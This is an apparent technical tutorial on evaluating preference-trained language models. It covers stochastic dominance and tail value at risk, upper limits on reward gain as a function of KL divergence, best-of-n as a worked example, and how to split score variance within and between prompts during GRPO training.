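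Reversing the signs gives a more worrying case. A policy that scores +0.1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2 has a win rate of 80% but a mean gain of −0.32. Reporting only the win rate would hide that one answer in five is much worse.

### Stochastic dominance

*Stochastic dominance* compares whole distributions and often declines to name a winner. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution of a model's scores, so that *F*(*t*) is the probability of a score of *t* or less. The policy has *first-order dominance* over the reference model if

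$$F_\pi(t)\le F_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\quad\text{for every } t$$

The policy has first-order dominance over the reference model if, at every threshold, the policy is no more likely than the reference model to score at or below it. Equivalently, each of the policy's quantiles is at least as high as the reference model's. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that first-order dominance holds exactly when the policy's average utility is at least as high as the reference model's for every utility function that never decreases as the score rises.

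If the policy has first-order dominance over the reference model, no order-preserving change to the judge's scale can make its mean gain negative. The calibrated reward also never decreases as the score rises, so if the policy dominates on a prompt, its win rate there is at least 50%. On a given prompt, a positive mean gain can therefore occur with a win rate below 50%, or a negative mean gain with a win rate above 50%, only when neither model dominates.

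*Second-order dominance* is easier to satisfy. It compares the areas under the two curves up to each threshold:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{t}F_\pi(s)\,ds\;\le\;\int_{-\infty}^{t}F_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,ds\quad\text{for every } t$$

Second-order dominance can also be checked with the *tail value at risk*, the average score of the worst fraction *p* of answers. The policy has second-order dominance over the reference model if its average is at least as high for every *p* from 0 to 1. At *p* = 1 the average covers all the answers, so second-order dominance implies a mean at least as high. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) explains that every risk-averse user, meaning anyone who values a higher score but gains less from each further point, would then prefer the policy. For example, a policy that always scores 0.2 has second-order dominance over a reference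 model that scores −1 or +1 with equal probability. The policy does not have first-order dominance, because the reference model scores +1 half the time.

In the example with a mean gain of +0.32, neither model dominates the other in the first-order or second-order sense. The policy fails the first-order test because it has an 80% chance of scoring below 0 and the reference model has none, and the reference model fails because only the policy ever scores above 0. For the second-order test, the policy's worst 5% of answers average −0.1 against the reference model's 0, but over all answers the policy averages 0.32 against 0. The two models' averages are equal over the worst 84% of answers (*p* = 0.84). A risk-averse user might choose either model, depending on how strongly they dislike small losses.

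With the signs reversed, the policy's worst answers average less than 0 for every *p*, so the reference model has second-order dominance. Every risk-averse user would choose the reference model, even though the policy has an 80% win rate.

Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, since a single very bad answer can break it. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how badly it fails. Their first-order *violation ratio* takes the squared gaps between the two models' quantiles and computes the share that goes against the claimed winner. In the +0.32 example, the policy is behind by 0.1 over 80% of the quantiles and ahead by 2 over the other 20%:

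$$\frac{0.8\times0.1^2}{0.8\times0.1^2+0.2\times2^2}\approx 0.01$$

The same calculation on the running totals of the quantiles, which correspond to second-order dominance, gives about 0.25. With only two models, the test favours the one whose ratio is below 0.5, so both versions favour the policy here. But squaring gives large gaps a lot of influence, so the low ratio is misleading if the judge overrates the answers that scored +2.

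Nitsure and colleagues used these measures to rank 12 models from 2023 on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic metrics into one score per answer. Flan-T5, a Google model, had the heaviest lower tail. It ranked close to last under the dominance rankings but sixth under mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts how often a model wins and ignores how badly it loses. The dominance ranking also agreed better with a ranking based on ChatGPT's grades, but this evidence is weakened because the ChatGPT ranking used second-order dominance too. In a second experiment, which measured the toxicity of text from five models, the first- and second-order rankings agreed with few exceptions.

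### When the lower tail must be reported

The mean gain and its interval are enough if the only question is which model scores higher on average. If both score distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the means and variances also determine the tails. In the invented example from the start, the reference model has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and the policy has 1.6 and 2.4. If these scores are bell-shaped, the two models' quantiles cross at a score of −2. About 6.7% of each model's answers score below that point, and the policy's score is lower at every quantile in that range. The worst 5% of answers average −3.35 for the policy and −3.13 for the reference model, even though the policy's overall mean is 0.6 higher.

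A mean and a variance are not enough to describe scores with a long tail or two separate peaks. A policy that scores 0 with probability 0.8 and +2 with probability 0.2 never scores lower than a reference model that always scores 0. But its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.8, so ranking models by mean minus standard deviation would place it at −0.4, below the reference model's 0. Nitsure and colleagues point out that this kind of rule can contradict second-order dominance, whereas tail value at risk cannot.

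The report should include the lower tail when a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good, as with medical advice or safety refusals, and also when the trained model's scores have higher variance or the histogram is visibly lopsided. A reasonable minimum is the average score of the worst 5% of answers from each model, with an interval from a bootstrap over prompts. This requires a large sample, since 400 answers leave only 20 in that tail.

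If the evaluator pools raw scores from all prompts, the worst 5% may just be answers to the prompts with the lowest offsets. Subtracting the reference model's average on each prompt removes the offset but introduces another error. With eight reference answers per prompt, each answer is part of the average subtracted from it, which shrinks the reference model's variance by an eighth. The policy's answers are not part of that average, so its sampling error adds an eighth to their variance. If the two models were identical, the policy's variance would still appear to be 9/7, or about 1.29, times the reference model's, and the policy would look riskier. The evaluator can avoid this by computing the average from half of the reference answers and comparing the policy with the other half.

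## How large a gain to expect from the reference model's spread of scores

### Reading the gain against KL divergence

Two policies can have the same mean gain even if one has moved much further from the reference model. Suppose both gain 0.6, the first at a KL divergence of 2 nats and the second at 20. Most developers would choose the first. Beirami and colleagues explain that a small divergence implies the policy has largely kept the reference model's capabilities. Researchers therefore usually compare training methods by plotting the average score or the win rate against the divergence.

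The divergence only roughly indicates what the policy has kept from the reference model. An average of 2 nats could come from a slight change to every answer, or from 1% of answers that the reference model would almost never have written.

To estimate the divergence, the evaluator samples *N* answers from the policy and compares the probabilities that the two models assign to them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ln\pi(y_i|x_i)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x_i)\big],\qquad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot|x_i)$$

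An answer with a log probability of −120 under the policy and −126 under the reference model contributes 6 nats. Some answers contribute a negative amount, although the true average is never negative.

The answers have to come from the policy, because averaging the same log-probability difference over the reference model's answers gives minus the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). They should be sampled at temperature 1, as explained earlier, and without top-p. Training logs may give the divergence per token, in which case 0.02 nats per token is 6 nats for a 300-token answer.

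### The bell-shaped case

Suppose the reference model's scores on one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Since the optimal policy reweights answers by exp(*r*/β), the density of its scores is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2s^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac r\beta\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(r-m-s^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

The right-hand side comes from completing the square. It is another bell curve with the same standard deviation, and its mean is higher by *s*²/β. The KL divergence between two bell curves with standard deviation *s* and means *g* apart is *g*²/(2*s*²). Therefore

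$$\text{gain}=\frac{s^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{s^2}{2\beta^2},\qquad \text{gain}=s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's answers only by their scores, so the divergence between the two models' score distributions equals the divergence between their answer distributions.

With *s* = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2 and the divergence is 2 nats. Halving β doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. Doubling *s* doubles the gain available at a given divergence, which is why the reference model's variance measures the room for improvement. If all its answers to a prompt get the same score, reweighting them can't raise the average. (Low variance can also slow the training itself, a separate effect.)

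In this case, the optimal policy's scores have exactly the same variance as the reference model's. If a trained policy's scores have a higher variance within a prompt, either the reference scores weren't bell-shaped or training didn't reach this optimum.

### An upper limit for any policy

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that no policy can gain more than σ√(2 KL) if the reference scores are *sub-Gaussian*. This means roughly that their tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. Precisely, there must be a number σ such that, for every *t*,

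$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t(r-m)}\big]\le\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The proof starts from a standard inequality, which holds for any function *f* of the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^f]$$

Setting *f* = *t*(*r* − *m*) for a positive *t*, applying the sub-Gaussian condition and dividing by *t* gives

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

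The right-hand side is smallest at *t* = √(2 KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL). This limit holds however the policy was trained, and Mroueh stresses that a better algorithm can't break it. The limit is higher for distributions with heavier tails. For sub-gamma distributions, it has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

Mroueh also bounds the gain using the policy's tails and the reverse divergence. The gain is at most σ_π√(2 KL(π_ref‖π)), where σ_π is the counterpart of σ for the policy's scores. An evaluator with stored reference answers can estimate this divergence from them and use the lower of the two limits.

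*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of *R*√(KL/2) on the gain for a judge whose scores lie between 0 and some maximum *R*. This limit requires no estimate of the spread, but it soon becomes useless as KL grows. At 2 nats it already equals *R*, the largest possible gain.

For a bell curve, σ equals the observed standard deviation *s*, but in general σ is at least as large as *s* and can be much larger. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, and the judge gives 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Then *s* is about 0.10, while the smallest valid σ is about 0.33. A policy that solves the problem half the time has a divergence of 1.61 nats and a gain of 0.49, which is below Mroueh's limit of 0.59. Using *s* in place of σ would put the limit at 0.18 and wrongly rule out this gain.

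The discrepancy grows as success gets rarer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that the success rate reachable at a fixed divergence falls only as 1/ln(1/δ), where δ is the reference model's probability of success. The standard deviation falls much faster, roughly as √δ. If the reference model succeeds once in a million attempts, a policy at a divergence of 1.61 nats can still succeed about 15% of the time, whereas *s*√(2 KL) is about 0.2%.

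### The exact limit

Mroueh's limit needs σ, which is hard to estimate, and most distributions don't reach it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found the exact gain of the optimal policy π⋆ for any distribution of scores. Their derivation is short. It starts from the reward formula already given for DPO, applied to the optimal policy:

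$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\star(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Averaging this over the optimal policy's answers, and then over the reference model's, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln Z$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\star)+\beta\ln Z$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *Z*:

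$$\text{gain}=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\star)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. In the two-answer example from the start, with β = 1, the two divergences were about 0.13 and 0.14 nats. Their sum, 0.27, matches the rise in the average score from 0.55 to 0.83, apart from rounding.

This formula needs the optimal policy, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

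$$\text{gain}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(r,\,w\big),\qquad w=\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

The weight *w* is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability. To estimate the gain, one scores answers sampled from the reference model and subtracts their ordinary average score from their average weighted by *w*. The same samples give an estimate of the optimal policy's KL divergence. Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives a curve of the highest possible gain at each divergence. No other policy can lie above this curve, because a policy with the same divergence and a higher average score would also have a higher objective value.

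Both formulas give a gain of *s*²/β when the scores follow a bell curve. Two bell curves with equal standard deviations have the same divergence in both directions, so the Jeffreys divergence is *s*²/β², and multiplying by β gives *s*²/β. The weighted average of the scores is the optimal policy's mean, *m* + *s*²/β, and subtracting *m* leaves *s*²/β.

In the bell-shaped case the gain is exactly *s*√(2 KL), so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they claim that their result disproves the earlier belief that the gain scales with the square root of the KL divergence. The Jeffreys formula gives the same gain, because the β in front of the Jeffreys divergence has to shrink as the divergence grows, and here their product grows as the square root of the KL divergence. The bell-shaped case also achieves the earlier upper bound, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe as one that no policy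 can achieve.

The square-root formula is also a good approximation for small changes to almost any distribution. In the two-answer example, *s* is 0.55. At 0.13 nats, *s*√(2 KL) gives 0.28, close to the actual gain of 0.27. At 0.69 nats it gives 0.65, but the policy always picks the better answer by then and can't gain more than 0.55.

The exact formula rules out a square-root law that holds for every distribution at every divergence. Mroueh's inequality still holds as an upper limit, and *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), from two months later, derives it again and uses it.

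### Best-of-16 as a worked example

Best-of-*n* makes a useful test because its gain is easy to calculate. Its KL divergence is harder, since there are no token probabilities to compare. Many papers have used the formula

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If the reference model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when the *n* draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with most long answers. Mroueh showed that it is exact for continuous scores if each score belongs to only one answer.

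Take bell-shaped scores with *s* = 1 and *n* = 16. The divergence is ln 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats, and the upper limit on the gain is √(2 × 1.84), or about 1.92. The gain itself is the expected highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77. Best-of-16 therefore achieves 92% of the largest gain possible at its divergence. Other values of *n* give similar results:

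| *n* | KL divergence | Upper limit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

Best-of-*n* falls short of the limit because it changes the shape of the distribution. The best of 16 draws has a standard deviation of about 0.54, whereas the optimal policy keeps it at 1. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, showed that the two policies coincide exactly only if the reference scores have a hard maximum and thin out exponentially below it, which a bell curve does not do. They also proved that the two policies' distributions become close, per token, as answers get longer, assuming that the score is a sum of local contributions from neighbouring parts of the text and that *n* grows exponentially with the length.

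### How close trained policies come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with training runs on two tasks. The first used BeaverTails, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, with a 7-billion-parameter reference model. The second used TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, with a 1-billion-parameter model. They estimated the limit from 10,000 reference answers per prompt, and for best-of-*n* they varied *n* from 1 to 10,000.

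They also trained policies with two common reinforcement learning methods, repeating each with many different settings. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how much each update can change the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. The highest gains within the range of divergences they studied were:

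| | BeaverTails (0 to 9.14 nats) | TL;DR (0 to 7.96 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-*n* | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

GRPO reached 77% of the highest estimated limit on BeaverTails and 73% on TL;DR. PPO reached 75% on BeaverTails and 55% on TL;DR, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues considered that TL;DR run too noisy for their main comparison. The PPO run they used instead reached 0.187, or 48%. They found that both methods stayed well below the limit at every divergence they tested.

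The settings mattered a great deal. On BeaverTails, the best gain from a PPO run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the settings, so a low gain may say more about the tuning than about the room for improvement. Best-of-*n* also has a cost that the comparison leaves out: it generates *n* answers for every one it returns, while a trained policy generates one. And all these gains are in the judge's own scores. (The paper's separate results on imperfect judges belong with overoptimisation.)

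### Using the limit as a check

An evaluator can use the formula for bell-shaped scores to check whether a reported gain is plausible. The formula should use the spread of scores within each prompt, because a policy can't choose which prompts it answers. With several prompts, *s*² is the average within-prompt variance of the reference scores, and the divergence is also averaged over prompts. If the same answer gets different scores when it is scored again, the evaluator should subtract the variance of that noise from *s*², because choosing different answers can't turn it into a gain.

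In the invented example, the reference model's scores have a total variance of 4. If half of that variance is within prompts, *s* is about 1.41. Rearranging the formula shows that a gain of *g* requires a divergence of at least *g*²/(2*s*²), which is 0.09 nats for a gain of 0.6. If the policy's measured divergence is 10 nats, the limit on the gain is 1.41 × √20, or about 6.3. The policy's gain of 0.6 is less than a tenth of that, so most of the change in the policy did something other than raise this judge's scores.

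Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the divergence is 2 nats, which puts the limit at 1.0, but the measured gain is 1.5. Since no policy can exceed the true limit, either the computed limit or the measured gain must be wrong. The policy may have reached high scores that did not appear in the reference samples. An answer that the reference model gives once in 100 attempts will be missing from eight samples 92% of the time. Even with plenty of samples, *s* may be much smaller than σ, as in the example of the rarely solved problem. There may also be an ordinary error in the estimates. For instance, the evaluator may have sampled the reference answers at a lower temperature than the policy's, which makes their spread too small.

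The excess alone can't show which of these explanations is right or whether the newly reached scores are deserved. One policy might have learned to solve a problem that the reference model rarely solved, while another learned a rare phrase that the judge overrates. If the phrase and the solution were equally rare and scored equally, both policies would have the same gain, divergence and reference spread. Sampling more reference answers would show whether the spread was too small, but only a held-out judge or a person reading the high-scoring answers could tell the solution from the phrase.

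### Why the exact estimate fails at small β

The covariance estimate seems to avoid the problem of choosing σ, but it can only reweight answers that the reference model produced, so the estimated gain can never exceed the highest sampled score minus the average. If scores are bell-shaped with *s* = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain is 4, and half of the optimal policy's answers score more than 4 above the reference mean. The reference model produces such an answer about once in 32,000 attempts. The highest of 10,000 samples is on average only 3.85 above the mean, so an estimate from that many samples will usually be too low.

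Even before that point, the exponential weights put most of the estimate on very few answers. At β = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an answer's weight by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Aminian and colleagues define a measure of how well the reference model covers the optimal policy's answers, which equals the average of the squared weights, *w*². Dividing the number of samples by this average gives a rough effective sample size. For bell-shaped scores the average is exp(*s*²/β²), so with *s* = 1 and 10,000 samples:

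| β | True gain | KL divergence | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3,679 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 183 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | less than 1 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates converge slowly at small β, and that small samples make the limit look too low. But they consider about 1,000 answers per prompt enough, because the curves from 1,000 and 10,000 answers nearly overlap for most values of the divergence. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, since both samples would usually miss an answer that occurs once in a million attempts. A bootstrap would usually miss it too, because it only redraws answers already in the sample.

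The problem also affects how to read the paper's best-of-*n* result. With 10,000 samples, the estimated KL divergence can't exceed ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14. At that end, nearly all the weight on a typical prompt must rest on one or a few top answers, so the estimated limit is close to the highest of 10,000 scores minus the average. Best-of-10,000 has the same gain by construction, so the close match between 2.722 and 2.764 is unsurprising. The match at smaller divergences, where the weight is spread over many answers, is better evidence that best-of-*n* is nearly optimal. The problem doesn't explain the shortfall of PPO and GRPO, because underestimating the limit would make their shortfall look smaller.

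A trained policy's divergence is much easier to measure using the policy's own samples. For the optimal policy in the bell-shaped case, the difference in log probabilities has a standard deviation of √(2 KL), or 4 at a divergence of 8 nats, so 500 independent answers give a standard error of about 0.18. Evaluators who use the covariance estimate should also check how much of the total weight the highest-scoring answer carries on each prompt. If that share is often a third or more, they should collect more reference answers or stop the curve at a larger β.

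## What a higher variance indicates within one model's answers

In the invented example, the variance of the scores rises from 4.00 for the reference model to 5.76 for the policy. The same rise could have either of two causes. The policy's answers to the same prompt might differ more in quality, so a user is less able to predict how good an answer will be. Or its answers to each prompt might vary only as much as the reference model's, while its average scores differ more from prompt to prompt.

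### Splitting the variance by prompt

Let *m*(*x*) be a model's average score on prompt *x*. The total variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}(r(x,y))\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(m(x)\big)}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

Suppose another pair of models has these variances:

| | Within prompts | Between prompts | Total |
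|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Policy | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The total variance falls by only 8%, but the within-prompt variance falls by 60%, so someone who asks the policy the same question twice will usually get answers much closer in quality.

To estimate the within-prompt part, the evaluator computes the variance of the *k* scores on each prompt, dividing by *k* − 1, and averages the results over prompts. To estimate the between-prompt part, the evaluator divides the within-prompt part by *k* and subtracts the result from the variance of the prompt averages, because an average of a few answers also varies by chance. With eight answers per prompt, the reference model's prompt averages would have a variance of 4.125, of which 0.125 is sampling error. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and there are 500 prompts, the within-prompt estimate is typically off by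 about 2.4%, so a 60% fall could not be due to chance.

The average variance can hide differences between prompts. A fall from 1.0 to 0.4 could mean that every prompt's answers became more uniform, or that 60% of prompts have no variance left and the others haven't changed. Reporting the share of prompts whose scores are all equal helps tell these cases apart.

### Offsets and repeat-scoring noise

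The judge's offset for a prompt distorts the between-prompt variance but not the within-prompt variance, and this distortion doesn't cancel when one compares the two models.

If two prompts have offsets of +3 and −3 and a reference model answers both equally well, its average scores are 3 and −3, with a variance of 9. If the policy improves by 1 point on the first prompt only, its averages are 4 and −3, and the variance rises to 12.25. If it improves by 1 point on the second prompt instead, its averages are 3 and −2, and the variance falls to 6.25. The improvement is the same size in both cases, but whether the variance rises or falls depends on an arbitrary offset.

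The evaluator should use the variance of the per-prompt gains to find out whether the policy improved unevenly, because the offsets cancel in the gains. The gains here are 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, and their variance is 0.25 either way. With real samples, the evaluator also has to subtract each model's within-prompt variance divided by *k* from this variance.

If a judge's scores for the same answer vary from one scoring to the next, this noise mainly increases the within-prompt variance. Suppose the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts, and its scores for the same answer have a variance of 0.5. The within-prompt variances of 1.0 and 0.4 would then appear as 1.5 and 0.9, and the 60% fall would look like 40%. To correct this, the evaluator can estimate the noise variance and subtract it from both models' figures. Scoring a few hundred answers twice is enough for the estimate, which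 is half the average squared difference between the two scores.

### Why variance can rise and then fall as a model improves

If a judge scores answers only as right or wrong, a model with success rate *p* on a prompt has a within-prompt variance of *p*(1 − *p*). *p* is the only thing that matters:

| Success rate | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

A policy that improves from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly triples its variance, and improving further to 0.9 brings the variance back to where it started. A policy that gets worse, from 0.5 to 0.1, also lowers its variance. A higher or lower variance therefore doesn't by itself show whether the policy improved or got worse.

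With right-or-wrong scores, the total variance depends only on the overall success rate, so it gives no information beyond the mean. The split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance does. A model that succeeds on 50% of attempts has a total variance of 0.25 whether it solves every problem half the time or solves half the problems every time and the rest never. The variance is entirely within prompts in the first case and entirely between prompts in the second.

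Training can make a model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok and colleagues use *sharpening* to mean training that concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce. It improves success on a single attempt but often reduces the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. Suppose the reference model solves every problem 10% of the time, while the policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Training has raised the success rate from 10% to 50% and lowered the within-prompt variance from 0.09 to zero. But with 16 attempts per problem, the reference model would solve about 81% of the problems, and the policy would still solve 50%. The policy is therefore better when users see one answer, but the reference model is better when they can draw many answers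 and check them.

Small samples can make the variance look lower than it is. *Group* is the usual name for a set of answers that training samples for one prompt, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability that all *G* answers in a group get the same right-or-wrong score:

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With a success rate of 0.9, 43% of groups of eight answers will contain only successes and so have zero variance. Averaging the variances over many prompts still gives the correct value if each is computed by dividing by one less than the number of answers. Averaging standard deviations, which training logs often record, gives too low a value. In this example, the average would be about 0.21 if each group's variance is computed by dividing by the number of answers, while the true standard deviation is 0.30.

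### What happens to the variance during training

In most measurements from 2026, scores within a group become more uniform late in training. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) covers reasoning tasks scored right or wrong, where a group has zero variance if its answers are all wrong or all right. It reports that all-wrong groups are very common early in training, when the policy is weak, and that all-right groups become more common as the policy improves.

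*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) tracked training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with groups of 4 or 16 answers. The coefficient of variation of the rewards fell sharply at first, levelled off after about 500 steps and stayed above zero. Most of the improvement in accuracy came in those first 500 steps.

The fall in the coefficient of variation is weaker evidence of falling variance than it seems, because the coefficient is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the mean was rising. For right-or-wrong scores with success rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the coefficient falls from 3 to 1 to 0.33, while the standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then returns to 0.3. An evaluator who has only the coefficient should multiply it by the mean to get the standard deviation before drawing conclusions about the variance.

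Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured the share of groups with no variance at all. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that alternately answered prompts and wrote the rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) by which a fixed judge scored the answers. They checked the same 100 prompts at five points:

| Training step | Groups with identical scores | Valid rubrics |
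|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
| 400 | 27% | 87% |
| 600 | 27% | 99% |
| 800 | 29% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 82% |

With 100 prompts, the changes up to step 800 could easily be due to chance. The final rise to 44% is probably real, but its cause is less clear. The policy's answers may have become more alike, or the rubrics may have become worse at distinguishing them, since the share of valid rubrics fell over the same period. The policy's average on five other benchmarks hardly improved, from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000.

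*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found a similar trend in models that operate a phone's screen. Groups with equal or nearly equal rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. The paper attributes this to coarse rewards combined with an increasingly deterministic policy.

### Uniform answers or a judge that cannot tell them apart

Chen and colleagues separate these two causes by looking at the answers as well as the scores. When a group's scores are nearly equal, they compute two measures of how varied the answers are:

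- **Wording.** The number of distinct three-token sequences across the group, divided by the total number of such sequences.
- **Meaning.** The average distance between the answers after another model has turned each one into a vector.

If both measures are low, they conclude that the policy is repeating itself. Otherwise they blame the rubric and use the group to train a better one. This is a sensible first check, but a good rubric can fail it. Eight correct proofs of one theorem may differ in wording and method and still deserve the same score. Before replacing the judge, someone should read a few of these groups and check whether the answers differ in quality.

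The prompt may also be too easy or too hard for the policy. Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, point out that the spread of scores depends on the prompt and the policy together. A prompt that produced varied answers from the reference model may produce uniformly good ones from the policy. They had a language model compare two answers from the policy to each prompt. If it could not tell them apart in quality, it added a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The prompts it picked out had higher average scores and lower variance than the others. (It also looked for an absence of weaknesses, so it would tend to pick easy prompts rather than impossible ones.)

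Training on the modified prompts gave an average of 51.96 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.51 for fixed prompts and rubrics and 51.04 for adapting only the rubrics. The differences are small, but they suggest some of the missing variance came from the prompts and not from the judge. An evaluator can use the same method by adding a requirement to a prompt. If the variance returns, the original prompt was probably too easy.

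A policy's average score can also stop rising before the policy has learned all it can. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this happens when the policy reliably solves some prompts and reliably fails the rest, since neither kind provides a training signal. If the policy has learned all it can, training should stop, but if the signal is missing, the reward should be changed. Counting the all-right and all-wrong prompts separately is a good start. If many are all wrong, it is worth drawing several hundred more answers to some of them, because even a few successes would show that the policy can still learn to solve them.

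### Why low variance can slow training

So far, within-prompt variance has described a finished policy. It also affects how quickly the policy can learn. Razin and colleagues start from another way to write the variance on one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big(r(x,y)\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *y* and *y*′ are two answers drawn independently from the same model, so the variance measures how much the judge's scores differ across the answers this model is likely to write. An answer the model almost never writes has almost no effect on the variance unless its score is extreme.

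*Policy gradient* methods, which include PPO and GRPO, change the policy's parameters θ in the direction that raises the average score fastest. For one prompt, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[(r-m)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(y|x)\Big]$$

Each answer contributes to the policy gradient in proportion to how far its score is from the average *m*. If all the likely answers score close to *m*, their contributions are small. More precisely, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the scores times a quantity that depends only on the policy.

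A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it quickly grew. Razin and colleagues proved that it can't, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. From this they derived a lower bound on training time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

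where *r* is the training judge's score and the average covers the training prompts. The bound applies to the judge's own score and to true quality alike. It leaves out factors that depend on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network.

Because the minimum time scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, the variance has a modest effect unless it is tiny. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.4 raises the minimum time by 36%, while reducing it a thousandfold raises the minimum tenfold. Since the bound is only a minimum, training with a high-variance judge may still be slow. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

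### Why a perfectly accurate judge can teach slowly

A judge's accuracy is the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of three answers, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. A judge that scores them at 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 orders every pair correctly, but the variance of its scores is 250,000 times smaller than that of the true qualities. This makes the minimum training time about 63 times longer than it would be if the judge's scores matched the true qualities.

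Razin and colleagues also proved that training with an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise true quality much faster than training with an accurate one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, and a reward model scores the best one far above the rest but puts all the others in reverse order. It ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it can still raise true quality quickly if the reference model already writes the best answer reasonably often, because training only has to make that one answer more likely. They proved this for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer.

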